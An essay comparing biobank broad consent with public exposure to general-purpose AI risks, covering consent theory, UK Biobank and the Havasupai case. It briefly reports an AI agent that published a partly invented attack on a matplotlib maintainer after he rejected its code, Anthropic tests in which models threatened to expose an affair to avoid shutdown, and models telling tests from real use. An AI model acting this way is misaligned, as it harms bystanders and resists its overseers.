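# Can the public consent to the risks of general-purpose AI?

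## What consent does, and why biobanks are compared with AI

Consent gives others permission to do something to a person that they would otherwise have no right to do. Most modern theory of consent comes from medicine, and it assumes that a doctor can describe what they propose to do before the patient agrees or refuses. Biobanks, which store human samples and linked health data for many future studies, can describe those studies only in outline because most do not exist yet. Companies that release general-purpose AI models are in a similar position, because their customers use the models in ways that no one listed beforehand. Some of the resulting risks fall on people who are not customers.

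Someone who joined UK Biobank in 2009 spent about two hours at an assessment centre and gave roughly three tablespoons of blood, plus saliva and urine. To enrol, the donor pressed "I agree" beside seven statements on a touch-screen and then signed. One statement in UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) gave permission for long-term storage and use of the samples in health-related research, even after the donor's death. UK Biobank told donors in its *Further Information Leaflet* (2009) that it was "impossible to predict all of the uses" over the next few decades. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko and colleagues, 2025) describes one use that would have been hard to foresee, a model trained on data from 400,000 of these donors to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The model adapts the GPT design behind ChatGPT, which nobody had invented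 when the donors signed.

Scott Shambaugh had signed no consent form when an AI agent, a program that uses AI models to act with little supervision, published an attack on him. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free plotting library for the programming language Python, and in February 2026 he had rejected a code change the agent submitted. The agent looked into his past work and personal details, and its partly invented attack attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib already required any new code to have a human behind it who understood the changes. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. The owner had switched the agent between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh estimates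 a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction and a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack.

Neither the donor nor Shambaugh could have read a description of what would happen. But only the donor had a consent form, and could have declined to sign it. In Shambaugh's case, refusing triggered the agent's actions.

### What consent changes

A surgeon who cuts into a patient without her permission wrongs her gravely, but the same cut is acceptable if she consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that philosophers sometimes call this the moral "magic" of consent. The patient has a claim against the surgeon, meaning that he owes her a duty to leave her body alone. By consenting, she waives the claim and releases him from the duty. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) defines valid consent by this effect and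 explains why people would want the power to give it. They need default protection against interference with their bodies and property, but they also need to be able to lower it to get surgery and much else of value from one another. A standard of consent can therefore be too lax to protect people or too strict to let them have these benefits.

A person can therefore waive only her own claims. A patient who consents to an operation does not consent for the patient in the next bed. Consent also doesn't settle everything about an act. People consent to foolish operations, and no one thinks each citizen must agree before a government changes traffic rules, even though the changes greatly affect who dies on the roads. Releasing an AI model is in some ways like an operation and in others like a change to traffic rules.

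Agreement waives a claim only if it meets certain conditions. The person must be competent, meaning able to understand the facts and make a decision based on them. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient's agreement to an operation is invalid because her physician got it after giving her a sedative that happened to dull her concern about risk. The person must also choose voluntarily, unlike a man who joins a study because an officer threatens him with undeserved prison. The other party must disclose the relevant facts, which in medicine are the procedure's purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The person must understand these facts, at least to some degree. Finally, the other party must stay within the scope of the agreement; consent to a biopsy doesn't cover an amputation.

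A lack of decent options does not by itself void consent, though a threat that takes options away usually does. Some writers disagree, holding that a poor man cannot voluntarily join a risky trial if it is his only way to get a life-saving drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a good reply: by that reasoning, a rich patient could not voluntarily take a nasty drug that is her only alternative to death, and doctors would have to withhold it.

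### Disclosure or understanding

Patients and research volunteers regularly misunderstand what researchers have told them. Many do not realize that they may receive a placebo, or that a trial is meant more to produce knowledge than to treat them. If valid consent requires understanding, a good deal of medicine goes ahead without valid consent, but if it requires only fair disclosure, these misunderstandings may not matter.

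Dougherty groups earlier writers by how they handle this. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp require full understanding because they see consent as an act of self-government, which must be intentional. The understanding can come from any source, so a patient who is a specialist needs no briefing. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill see consent as communication, so the doctor must disclose the facts and the patient must understand them. Gopal Sreenivasan requires much less understanding. The researcher must take reasonable steps to explain everything that matters, but the volunteer need only know what consenting means and roughly what will happen to her, such as getting an injection.

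Dougherty finds all of these too simple, and starts instead from what the person asking for consent owes to the person giving it. A physician who does not mention that removing the prostate causes sterility has not put his patient in a fair position to choose. If the patient agrees because of that omission, the physician cannot use the agreement to justify the operation. But the physician only has to disclose what he can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty imagines a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone has discovered the dangers of radioactivity, and another who does it in 2000 without mentioning them. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher failed to disclose the dangers.

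So far this favours Sreenivasan's side, and Dougherty adds that someone who skips a disclosure of reasonable length is responsible for her own ignorance. Dougherty then considers a harder case, in which mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a damaged shelter. A medic could pull her out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who can do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses on her first. A third option would crush her foot. They share no language, so the medic gestures that he could move her, and she gives a thumbs-up. He has done all he could to explain, yet it is hard to believe that she has consented to a 50% risk of paralysis. Dougherty concludes that disclosure is not enough for valid consent, and that a person must also know the central facts, such as the existence and rough size of the major risks and what could happen otherwise.

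The case is persuasive, and it shows that valid consent requires a minimum understanding, however honest the other side's efforts are. A thumbs-down from the refugee would still have counted for something, however little she knew. People can validly refuse even when they know too little to validly agree, which matters for a technology that few of those exposed to it understand.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

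People ordinarily use "risk" for three situations that differ in how much a person can know. In the strict sense, someone faces a risk when she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as the medic does. She faces uncertainty when she knows the possible outcomes but has no good estimate of their probabilities. She is in ignorance when nobody has identified some of the possible outcomes, like radiation sickness in 1900.

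Consent works quite well for risks. Dougherty allows that a patient who cannot grasp what a side effect is may still accept it, provided she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is. Under uncertainty, the likelihood is unknown. Under ignorance, the severity is unknown too, and doctors can disclose only that they don't know. Medical ethics accepts this up to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that ignorance of side effects does not prevent informed consent when it comes purely from the early stage of the science. An early drug trial, however, involves one substance and a limited number of volunteers, whom doctors can monitor.

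Another difficulty is how much an agreement to unknown uses covers. Suppose Taylor asks Cameron, "May I surprise you?", and Cameron agrees. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can fairly object that the agreement did not cover it. Dougherty leans, with some hesitation, towards the view that Cameron consented only to the range of things people ordinarily mean by a surprise. If so, an agreement to unknown uses covers only what fits the signer's rough idea of them. A UK Biobank donor's idea of "health-related research" was probably broad enough to cover a disease-predicting model. It is much harder to say what a member of the public who agreed to "uses of AI" would have in mind.

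AI developers face all of these conditions at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Everyone could name that danger, even though it was uncertain whether the models posed it. But new capabilities also sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The attack on Shambaugh was a danger that people could have named. An agent attacking someone's reputation was imaginable by 2025, when Anthropic, a leading AI company, saw models in its own tests threaten to expose an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived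 and extremely unlikely, and no one could have said when such an attack would happen or to whom.

Developers know that their tests miss things, which puts them in a worse position than Dougherty's researcher of 1900, who did not suspect there was anything to find. So any duty to disclose what they can reasonably be expected to know must cover the gaps in their testing as well as the results.

### Users, sources of data and bystanders

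Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas older systems specialised in one function or domain. The same model may write software, summarise research and operate a computer, and other companies may adapt it for a hospital or a law firm. Its uses are therefore not fixed at release. Deployment means making a system available for use outside the developer's own testing. It often happens in several steps, as when a company releases a model, someone else builds an agent around it, and a third person runs the agent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. No one in this chain ever has a full list of uses to show the people affected.

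Those people relate to a system in different ways. A user has chosen to work with it, or at least has accepted its terms. A source of training data wrote, drew or recorded something that the developer used to train it. A bystander is exposed to its risks without having agreed to use it, as Shambaugh was. One person can be in all three groups. A translator might use one company's chatbot, find her published work in the training data of another's, and lose commissions because her clients use a third.

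Most writing on consent and AI concerns the sources of data. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that an actor who lets a company record his voice for audiobooks cannot foresee everything a model might later generate in that voice, from political endorsements to hate speech. They add that he cannot properly withdraw his consent, because removing his influence from a trained model is close to impossible. These are serious complaints about what a company takes from someone, but consent to risk concerns what a company or its customers may expose someone to. A developer could license all its training data and pay well for it, and an agent built on the model could still have written the post about Shambaugh.

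Biobanks are compared with general-purpose AI because in both fields somebody has to decide once, early on, about a long series of uses that other people will think of later. The comparison is also relevant to the debate about consent to the use of people's data, since biobank donors are a source of data too.

### Why biobanks gave up asking each time

Before biobanks spread, research ethics required specific consent, which means that researchers describe each study to participants and ask them before it begins. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, give three reasons why this rule broke down: researchers may reuse the same samples in dozens or hundreds of projects a year, biobanks keep the samples for years or decades, and they recruit donors before anyone has planned, or even thought of, most of the research. If UK Biobank asked each of its intended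 500,000 donors about a hundred studies a year, it would have to send fifty million requests. Many donors would stop answering, which would bias the results, and others would agree without reading, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

The risks had also changed. Once the blood is stored, further studies do the donor almost no physical harm. A leak of her medical or genetic information could still hurt her, as could research that offends her values. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that both risks depend more on how the biobank is run than on any particular study. She would learn little about either from a consent form that describes one study in detail.

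Part of this applies to AI. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose systems by early 2026, and no one could seek consent from every person whom each use might affect. Much of the danger also depends on how developers test, monitor and restrict their models, and they could describe those policies in advance. But the danger from AI is greater. UK Biobank could tell donors in its *Information Leaflet* (2010) that their risk of harm was minimal and that it had insurance for harm caused by negligence. No AI developer can honestly promise the public that the risk is minimal.

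Most biobanks adopted broad consent, in which a donor agrees once, at enrolment, to a range of later studies within stated limits, and an ethics committee oversees those studies. Critics object that a donor who does not know what the studies will be is not informed about them.

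## Broad consent: agreeing to uses that nobody can list

The seriousness of that objection depends on how much a donor must know about a study before she can agree to it. *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?* (Hansson, Dillner and colleagues, 2006) places broad consent on a scale that runs from consent for one particular study to consent with no restrictions on purpose.

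Suppose a woman gives a blood sample. Under specific consent, researchers ask to use it to find out whether folic acid in pregnancy affects the risk of autism, and they must ask again before using it for anything else. Under tiered consent, she chooses from a list of uses, and might allow research on cancer and heart disease but not research by private companies. Under broad consent, she agrees once to, say, any health-related research that an ethics committee approves. Under blanket consent, she agrees to every use, which could include police work or an artwork.

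Broad consent can easily become blanket consent. Hansson (2008) stresses in *Ethics and biobanks* that broad consent covers only biomedical research, not the use of samples for criminal investigations, paternity disputes or immigration control. But in *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, people who worked with Malaysian biobanks all said their biobanks used broad consent, and then described something closer to blanket consent.

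### The argument against broad consent

The critics' argument goes like this:

1. Consent is valid only if it is informed.
2. A donor who gives broad consent cannot know which studies researchers will later do with her sample.
3. Her consent to a study is informed only if she knows which study it is.
4. So broad consent is not valid consent to those studies.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that consent must be informed. Hansson and colleagues come closest when they argue that banning broad consent would restrict people's autonomy. They don't think we respect a competent adult by stopping her if she wants to let researchers use her blood without hearing the details. Hofmann, in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009), replies that this confuses autonomy with liberty. A person may be free to sign anything, but on the usual view she acts autonomously only if she understands enough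 to think the decision over.

Hofmann also points out that if fewer restrictions meant more respect, blanket consent would be the most respectful kind. Hansson and colleagues accept this, but reject blanket consent for a different reason: samples that are valuable for medical research could be used up for commercial or political purposes. But if the good of society can override a donor's wish to give blanket consent, it is hard to see why it could not also override her wish to give broad consent. Hofmann's argument is the stronger one. Defenders of broad consent do not need to win this dispute, however, because they can agree that consent must be informed and still ask what the donor must be informed about.

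She cannot know which particular studies will come later, but she can know what kind they will be. Neil Manson, in *The ethics of biobanking*, reports that defenders of broad consent often argue that all consent is to types of action. A patient who agrees to a hernia operation does not agree to each movement of the scalpel. Volunteers in an ordinary trial agree to let a research team examine them, and nobody asks them to sign again when one researcher replaces another. So specific and broad consent differ only in degree, but the degree matters. "You may borrow my car" and "you may borrow anything I own" both permit a type of action, and few people would say the second to a stranger.

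Hansson and colleagues reject the remaining claim, that a donor must know which study she is agreeing to. In their view, consent is properly informed if the information covers everything relevant to the person's choice, and general information may be enough if many studies carry the same essential risks and benefits. Suppose a biobank runs a hundred studies on the same stored data, and a leak is equally likely and equally harmful in each. Describing a particular study would give the donor no new information about her risk.

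That is a good answer for donors who care only about risk, but many people also care what the research is for. Someone who objects to the genetic selection of embryos would want to know if a study used her data for that purpose, even if the data were perfectly safe. The critics ask for too much when they say donors must know every study, but donors do need to know more than the average risk.

### Consent to governance

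Many defenders reply that the donor is consenting to a known arrangement for deciding which studies go ahead, not to the unknown studies themselves. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* (2017) calls this "consent to governance", in which the donor stops controlling each project and trusts a governing group that should include some of the participants. Mark Sheehan, a bioethicist, stated the conclusion in the title of a 2011 article, *Broad consent is informed consent*. Gert Helgesson, one of Hansson's co-authors, also published *In Defense of Broad Consent* in 2011.

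An investor who puts her savings into a managed fund does something similar. She doesn't know which shares the manager will buy, but she knows the fund's aims and fees and how to get her money out. The manager doesn't wrong her by buying shares without asking her first, even if they later fall. He does wrong her if he buys something outside the fund's aims, such as a racehorse. On this view, a consent form that describes the science at length but barely covers who will make the decisions gives the donor the wrong information.

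Hansson and colleagues consider broad consent acceptable under three conditions. The biobank must handle personal information safely, donors must have the right to withdraw, and an ethics review board must approve new studies and any change in the biobank's legal or ethical authority. Approval of changes in authority is important because, without it, a donor could agree to one set of rules and find herself under another.

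Hofmann criticizes all three. A biobank cannot promise to handle information safely when nobody knows what it will reveal in twenty years or who will want it then. Police have already identified a murderer from a sample that a Swedish hospital biobank had collected for diagnosis. A right to withdraw is of little use to people who do not know, or have forgotten, that they are in a biobank. If the biobank tells them about every study, it might as well ask for specific consent. Review boards differ from one another, sometimes miss breaches of the law, and cannot stop a court from ordering a biobank to hand over samples.

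Hofmann concludes that the conditions are either so strict that no biobank could meet them or so loose that they don't protect anyone. This conclusion is too hasty. He himself notes that a strict reading would rule out all research in which information security is hard to guarantee, which suggests that the strict reading is wrong. Hospitals can't guarantee that medical records will never leak either, but patients still have good reason to prefer a hospital that encrypts them.

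Hansson and colleagues say that donors may give broad consent if the risk of future research is low and well controlled. Hofmann's reply to this argument is harder to answer. He asks how anyone could know that the risk is low when broad consent is meant to permit research that nobody has thought of. Past experience with stored samples is some evidence, but the danger from information is hard to forecast because it depends on what people will later be able to do with it. A donor can reasonably accept this if the biobank limits who gets the data, but she is then relying on those limits rather than on a forecast of the risk.

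Hofmann accepts that biobank donors may "authorise" research that they know little about, provided that a third party assesses it and that they can withdraw. He objects to calling this consent, because the word gives the impression that the ethical questions are already settled. He also uses an example to show how permission for one use can be extended to others once people use the word loosely. Hansson, Helgesson and co-workers had argued that researchers could use samples given for cancer research in other research too, since the donors had not refused. Hofmann asks whether, if Hansson and co-workers agreed to give £900 from their bank account to a cancer research charity, the charity could take £9,000 on the ground that they evidently like cancer research.

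He anticipates the complaint that he is only playing with words. The complaint is partly true, because if consent is valid when it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong a person, then a donor's authorisation is valid consent whenever her agreement is what gives the researchers permission. But the word "authorisation" is useful in practice, since a biobank that says it has the donor's authorisation must still explain why its limits and its review board are good enough. If it says it has her consent, it may think it has nothing more to explain.

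### O'Neill on how specific consent can be

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that specific consent makes sense as a standard, though some critics fault broad consent for failing to meet it. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she observes that people agree to an action under some description, and that this does not commit them to other descriptions that follow from it. Some parents at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, had agreed to the removal of tissue and were outraged to learn that doctors had removed organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right, as a point of logic, to say they had not consented to that.

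O'Neill argues against responding to this with more detailed forms, because "more specific consent is not invariably better consent". Anyone can always add detail to a description, so no form will ever be complete. Long forms also wear people out, and may teach doctors and patients to treat consent as ticking boxes.

But the same logic causes trouble for broad consent. A donor who agrees to "health-related research" has not necessarily agreed to a particular future study, even if that study is health-related research. She may be like Dougherty's Cameron, who agreed to a surprise and was then punched.

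O'Neill thinks consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Donors should therefore get a small amount of accurate information and easy ways to ask for more and to withdraw their consent. A donor who reads only the first page has judged that one page is enough, and nobody has deceived her. If she can withdraw whenever she likes, nobody is coercing her. She can also refuse freely, because a tissue donor who refuses loses only the chance to be generous. In the discussion of her paper, O'Neill accepted that general consent should cover later studies of anonymous data if there are proper safeguards.

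Valid consent requires more than freedom from deception and coercion. In Dougherty's example, a medic gestures to a trapped refugee without deceiving or coercing her, yet her thumbs-up still isn't consent to a 50% risk of paralysis. But the refugee also has no way to ask questions, and O'Neill would insist that she have one. Easy access to more information is therefore essential to O'Neill's account, and a biobank that offers general information with no way to learn more does not satisfy it.

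O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, raises a problem that also applies to consent to governance. Large genetic databases hold more information than anyone can grasp, even with scientific training. The usual remedy is to add institutional safeguards, but donors then have to understand those too, and they can be as baffling as the genetics. Genetic data also reveal things about people who never consented. If a young woman learns that she carries the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder, she may also learn that a healthy parent will develop it.

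O'Neill suggests splitting consent into two stages. The public would first approve a system for collecting and using data, and individuals would then give more limited consent to take part in it. Iceland used this kind of process for a national genetic database, and critics complained about how it conducted the public stage. O'Neill adds that individuals need simple ways to check that the system is doing what they agreed to, and to hold those in charge accountable. Her proposal makes the donor's task manageable, but it does so by leaving much of the decision to politics.

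### Is there a right to control later uses?

A donor may also complain that broad consent leaves her with no say afterwards. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian law professor, and his colleagues have argued that people have a continuing right to control their health information, and that broad consent does not let them meaningfully exercise that right. Manson takes this objection seriously because it would count against broad consent even if the consent were fully informed.

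He grants that people have rights over their bodies and personal information, and uses the example of a borrowed camera to explain what control means. The owner tells a friend that he may use her camera tomorrow. That evening she sees a severe weather warning, so she calls him and tells him not to use it in the rain. She still has the right to change the terms after giving permission. A biobank donor who has given broad consent can't do this. She does not hear about each study, and if she dislikes one, her only option is to withdraw from all of them.

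Manson then changes the example. Someone asks to borrow a car on Sunday to visit a sick relative, and explains that she will make no other plans if the owner agrees. He agrees. He may still call to say that the car needs oil, but he ought not to withdraw his permission on Sunday morning. He has agreed to limit his future choices, as people do whenever they make a promise. She did not wrong him by asking, because he could have said no.

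Biobanks ask for the same sort of fixed permission, and Manson argues that nearly all medical research does too. A volunteer in a study that requires four blood samples can't negotiate to give only two. She can take part on the terms offered, refuse, or leave. Donors might well prefer more control, just as they might prefer a free laptop, but a biobank does not wrong them by failing to offer either. Using someone's blood without asking her would violate her right to control it, but asking her to accept limits on that right does not violate it.

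Manson's argument is convincing within its limits. He says he has not shown that broad consent is informed, or that biobanks ought to use it. The comparison with the car is weakest on time. The owner lends his car for a Sunday and knows what the borrower will do with it, whereas a donor may be committing for thirty years to uses she can't picture. People do make long promises, such as marriage, but the longer and vaguer a promise is, the more reason there is to let people out of it. The defence also depends on the donor being free to refuse at the start. A company couldn't use it to justify exposing Scott Shambaugh to an AI agent, because nobody asked him.

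### Why broad consent must also be deep

Mikkelsen and colleagues think that the debate went wrong by treating specific consent as the standard. In their view, consent to research has two aims. It should inform people about the goal of the research and its relevant risks and benefits, and it should let them exercise their autonomy by accepting or refusing. Many risks are not relevant. For example, researchers need not warn a volunteer that a bus might hit her on the way to the clinic, unless buses often hit people near the clinic.

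The relevant dangers for biobank donors are data leaks, which Mikkelsen and colleagues call informational risk, and research that violates the donors' values. Biobanks don't know which data will turn out to be useful, so they have an incentive to collect as much as they can and combine it with data from elsewhere, which increases the informational risk. Research could come to violate a donor's values if those values change after she enrols, or if scientists invent methods that neither she nor the biobank had imagined.

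They use this to derive three criteria for a good model of consent. The information criterion requires the biobank to explain the relevant risks and benefits, especially the informational risk. The value criterion requires the biobank to give donors a chance to judge whether the research fits their values and to decide accordingly. The duration criterion requires protection for as long as a donor takes part, including a real opportunity to reconsider and a right to withdraw that she can actually use.

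Specific consent does surprisingly badly. It probably fails the information criterion, since a form about one study gives the donor little information about the biobank's own security. Biobanks would also have to ask for most of these consents remotely, and some evidence suggests that people understand more when someone explains things to them in person.

Tiered consent can fail to protect a donor's values, although it seems to protect them better than broad consent does. Mikkelsen and colleagues describe a donor who ticks "cancer research" because she thinks it worthwhile and assumes it will never involve cloning human tissue, which she opposes. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in cancer research. The biobank has no record of her reasons, so it gives her sample to researchers who clone tissue. Another donor, who allows only "public" research, may not realise that public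 institutions do much of their research with companies. And whoever designs the options will tend to list the distinctions that the majority cares about. Mikkelsen and colleagues find similar faults in meta-consent, and argue that dynamic consent has the problems of whichever kind of consent it is used to collect.

They think broad consent meets the information criterion well, because the biobank can describe its own security, rules and management at enrolment. Because it asks only once, it can also spend time with each donor. But broad consent does poorly on values, since a broad description leaves many studies near the boundary, and on duration, since a donor who hears nothing for twenty years is unlikely to remember that she can leave. They therefore propose making broad consent "deep" as well, by adding two requirements.

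The first addition is a review of scope. Before each study, someone must decide whether it falls within what the donors agreed to, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. This requires the consent form to state the biobank's core values and list any kinds of research that it excludes. The reviewers must also consider whether a study might offend the values of minorities, even if most donors would not object.

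The biobank must also send all living, competent donors regular news, perhaps once a year, about recent results, newly approved studies and future plans. Many biobanks already do this as a courtesy, but Mikkelsen and colleagues would write it into the consent form as a condition, so that the consent is valid only as long as the biobank keeps sending the news. Some donors may tire of the newsletter, but they can ignore it, whereas they would have to answer a request for consent.

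These additions help, but the review of scope has the same weakness that Mikkelsen and colleagues find in tiered consent. Reviewers would protect a donor who opposes cloning only if the form had mentioned cloning or stated a value that clearly ruled it out. Mikkelsen and colleagues also allow the biobank's own administrators to do the review in some cases, and administrators usually want research to go ahead. They admit that some donors will still end up in studies they would have refused, and that a clearly defined scope will block some good research that donors would have accepted if asked. They defend deep broad consent as the best model available, and the evidence they give supports this as long as the informational risk stays modest. If a single use could do serious harm of a new kind, a description of the general arrangement would no longer tell people most of what they needed to know.

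### What the rules allow

Regulators have largely sided with the defenders. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people, has allowed broad consent for later research on identifiable samples and data since its revision in 2018. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, point out that the consent form must state how long the material may be used, but researchers can write "indefinitely". American researchers who remove the details that identify the donors may also use samples and health records without telling anyone or asking for consent.

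The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific, but Recital 33, an explanatory passage that accompanies the law, accepts consent to "certain areas of scientific research". The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent, says researchers cannot rely on broad consent to process health data for any future purpose. They can rely on it for different projects within the consent's stated scope if they add further safeguards. European law therefore permits broad consent but not blanket consent, at least where consent is the legal basis for using the data.

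International codes of ethics take a similar position, although they are not binding law. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobank guidelines, describes broad consent as the internationally endorsed default. It cites the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) and two World Medical Association declarations: the Declaration of Taipei on health databases and biobanks, and the 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research. The review adds that broad consent is legitimate only under certain conditions, and that trustworthy institutions and continuing communication matter more than the wording of the form.

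The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei gives donors more than Manson thinks biobanks owe them. It lets them alter their consent or withdraw their identifiable data and samples at any time, though only for future uses. Manson's argument shows that a biobank could ask for fixed permission without wronging anyone, but the Association evidently thinks it should not.

Most current proposals for reform concern time. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) notes that broad consent in Europe can last up to 30 years, during which laws, scientific practices and values may change radically. Rothstein and colleagues give the example of a healthy 25-year-old who donates blood and lets researchers see her present and future medical records. The records contain nothing embarrassing when she signs, but over the years they come to include mental illness, addiction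 or domestic violence. By then she has probably forgotten that researchers can read them, so she is unlikely to use her right to withdraw.

Rothstein and colleagues propose that American law should limit access to a donor's future identifiable records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again. Researchers might object that some donors will be impossible to find and others will refuse. Rothstein and colleagues reply that researchers would keep the samples and records they already had from donors they could not find, and would lose only new information. They add that donors have always had the right to withdraw, even when that inconveniences science.

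This is a modest change, and electronic contact has made it cheap. The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 limits permits to use electronic health data for research to ten years, though the holder can apply for ten more. But this limit applies to the researcher's permit, and as far as Rothstein and colleagues know, no European country has explicitly put a time limit on the access that a donor's original consent allows.

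### The conditions for valid broad consent

Defenders differ over how much broad consent needs around it. Hansson and colleagues did not require biobanks to keep donors informed. A later group of bioethicists, which included Hansson and met at a workshop organised by the US National Institutes of Health, asked for continuing communication as far as possible, according to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University (2015). Mikkelsen and colleagues made it compulsory. A donor's broad consent would satisfy the more demanding defenders if it met five conditions:

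1. The purpose has bounds. The form names a field of research, lists what it excludes, and states the values that will guide decisions about new proposals.
2. The risk is limited, and similar enough from one use to the next that a general description gives the donor a fair idea of what she is accepting.
3. A body independent of the researchers reviews each new use before it begins, and checks that it falls within the scope of the consent as well as that it is ethical.
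4. The biobank regularly tells donors what it has done and what it plans to do, without waiting for them to ask.
5. Donors can withdraw from future uses at any time without penalty, and the biobank reminds them that they can.

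## What happened when biobanks relied on broad consent

Bioethicists worked out these five conditions, but most donors seem to ask for less. Surveys suggest that a majority of people would join a biobank on broad consent, and that many who have joined would rather not be contacted again. But some object strongly when they learn what researchers did with their samples.

### What donors say they would accept

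In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (2017), Saskia Sanderson and colleagues tested whether broad consent makes people less willing to join a biobank. They contacted people through 11 American health-care systems and gave each person one of three descriptions of an imaginary biobank: tiered consent with controlled access to the data, broad consent with controlled access, or broad consent with open data sharing. About 66% of the 13,000 who replied said they would join, with no real difference between the three descriptions, although Sanderson and colleagues had expected the stricter versions to attract more people. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and people who distrust medical research were probably less likely to reply.

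For *Moral Concerns and the Willingness to Donate to a Research Biobank* (2015), Tom Tomlinson, Raymond De Vries and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 adults, chosen to represent the US population. About 68% would let a biobank use their samples in any research it approved. Willingness fell when the researchers described seven kinds of research that might trouble people morally, such as work to make abortions safer and more effective. De Vries and colleagues later reported that people who objected to more of these uses were more likely to want the biobank to ask them about each study. Yet a substantial minority found asking about each study unacceptable too.

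The two results are compatible. Sanderson's respondents each saw only one biobank, so they had nothing to compare it with. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* (Nogel, 2026) cites an American review which found that support for broad consent was often higher when it was the only option. Support fell when people could choose finer controls, or when companies might get access. So the 66% shows that most people would accept broad consent, but not that they prefer it or have thought about the uses they would dislike.

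People who have already joined a biobank can be even more relaxed. For *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) held 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants after a dispute about tissue. Hospitals often keep tissue after a biopsy, and UK Biobank wanted to let researchers use it. Participants had agreed to let UK Biobank follow their medical records, but the consent form did not mention tissue. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates such samples, advised that UK Biobank might have to ask for consent again. It reasoned that consent should mean people are not surprised, and about half of those who answered an internal survey had not realised that their records might include tissue.

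The donors in the focus groups saw no need for another form. Some had never thought about the tissue, and some had forgotten giving UK Biobank access to their records, but they supported the research anyway. "I don't want to have to think about it or be asked," one said. They expected repeated requests to waste money and drive people out of the study. They thought UK Biobank should decide which research was ethical, as long as it had proper review and kept in touch with them. Thompson and colleagues conclude that consent is the "opening act" of a relationship, and that the relationship matters more than the wording of the form.

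The 94 participants were probably some of UK Biobank's keenest donors, since they gave up their time without pay. Ninety of them were white, and a member of UK Biobank's staff attended every group. Their trust also rested partly on things that could change, such as the absence of scandal. One participant said "there hasn't been any scandal about Biobank that I've noticed". The last groups met in August 2023, and newspapers reported a scandal about UK Biobank that November.

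### The Havasupai samples

The best-known dispute over stored samples involves the Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of type 2 diabetes. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the tribe, who hoped to learn why diabetes was so common among them. The members understood that the research was about diabetes, but the form they signed described a broader project to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Many of them spoke English as a second language.

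The researchers looked for a genetic link to diabetes, but they and others also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The tribe's tradition is that its people originated in the canyon, but according to the migration research, their ancestors crossed from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, learned about the other studies in 2003 at a student's presentation at the university.

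The tribe banished the university's researchers from its land and sued, as did some of its members. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the project, maintained that she had acted ethically and had permission for wider research. The university settled in April 2010, Amy Harmon reported in the New York Times. It paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and returned the remaining blood. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the form covered the other studies.

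Schizophrenia is certainly a "behavioral/medical" disorder, so the university could argue that the consent form covered research on it. That argument is much harder to make for research on migration. But the researchers had talked with the tribe about diabetes, and a researcher who explains one purpose aloud and gets a signature for a wider one has not obtained broad consent to the wider one. Privacy safeguards could not have prevented this kind of harm, because several of the studies would have offended the tribe even if no one could have traced any sample to its donor.

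### Insurers and embryos

In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data several times with consultancies and technology firms that served insurers. Some of the data went to projects that aimed to help insurers predict who would develop a chronic disease. UK Biobank had once promised on its website that insurers would not get its data, even in anonymised form.

UK Biobank replied that this promise dated from before recruitment and had been replaced by the information donors received when they enrolled. That information allowed companies to do health-related research and ruled out giving insurers any individual's results. UK Biobank has a reasonable case based on the documents, but a donor who remembered the earlier promise had no particular reason to think it had lapsed. Predicting disease to help an insurer set prices is also an odd example of research for the public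 good.

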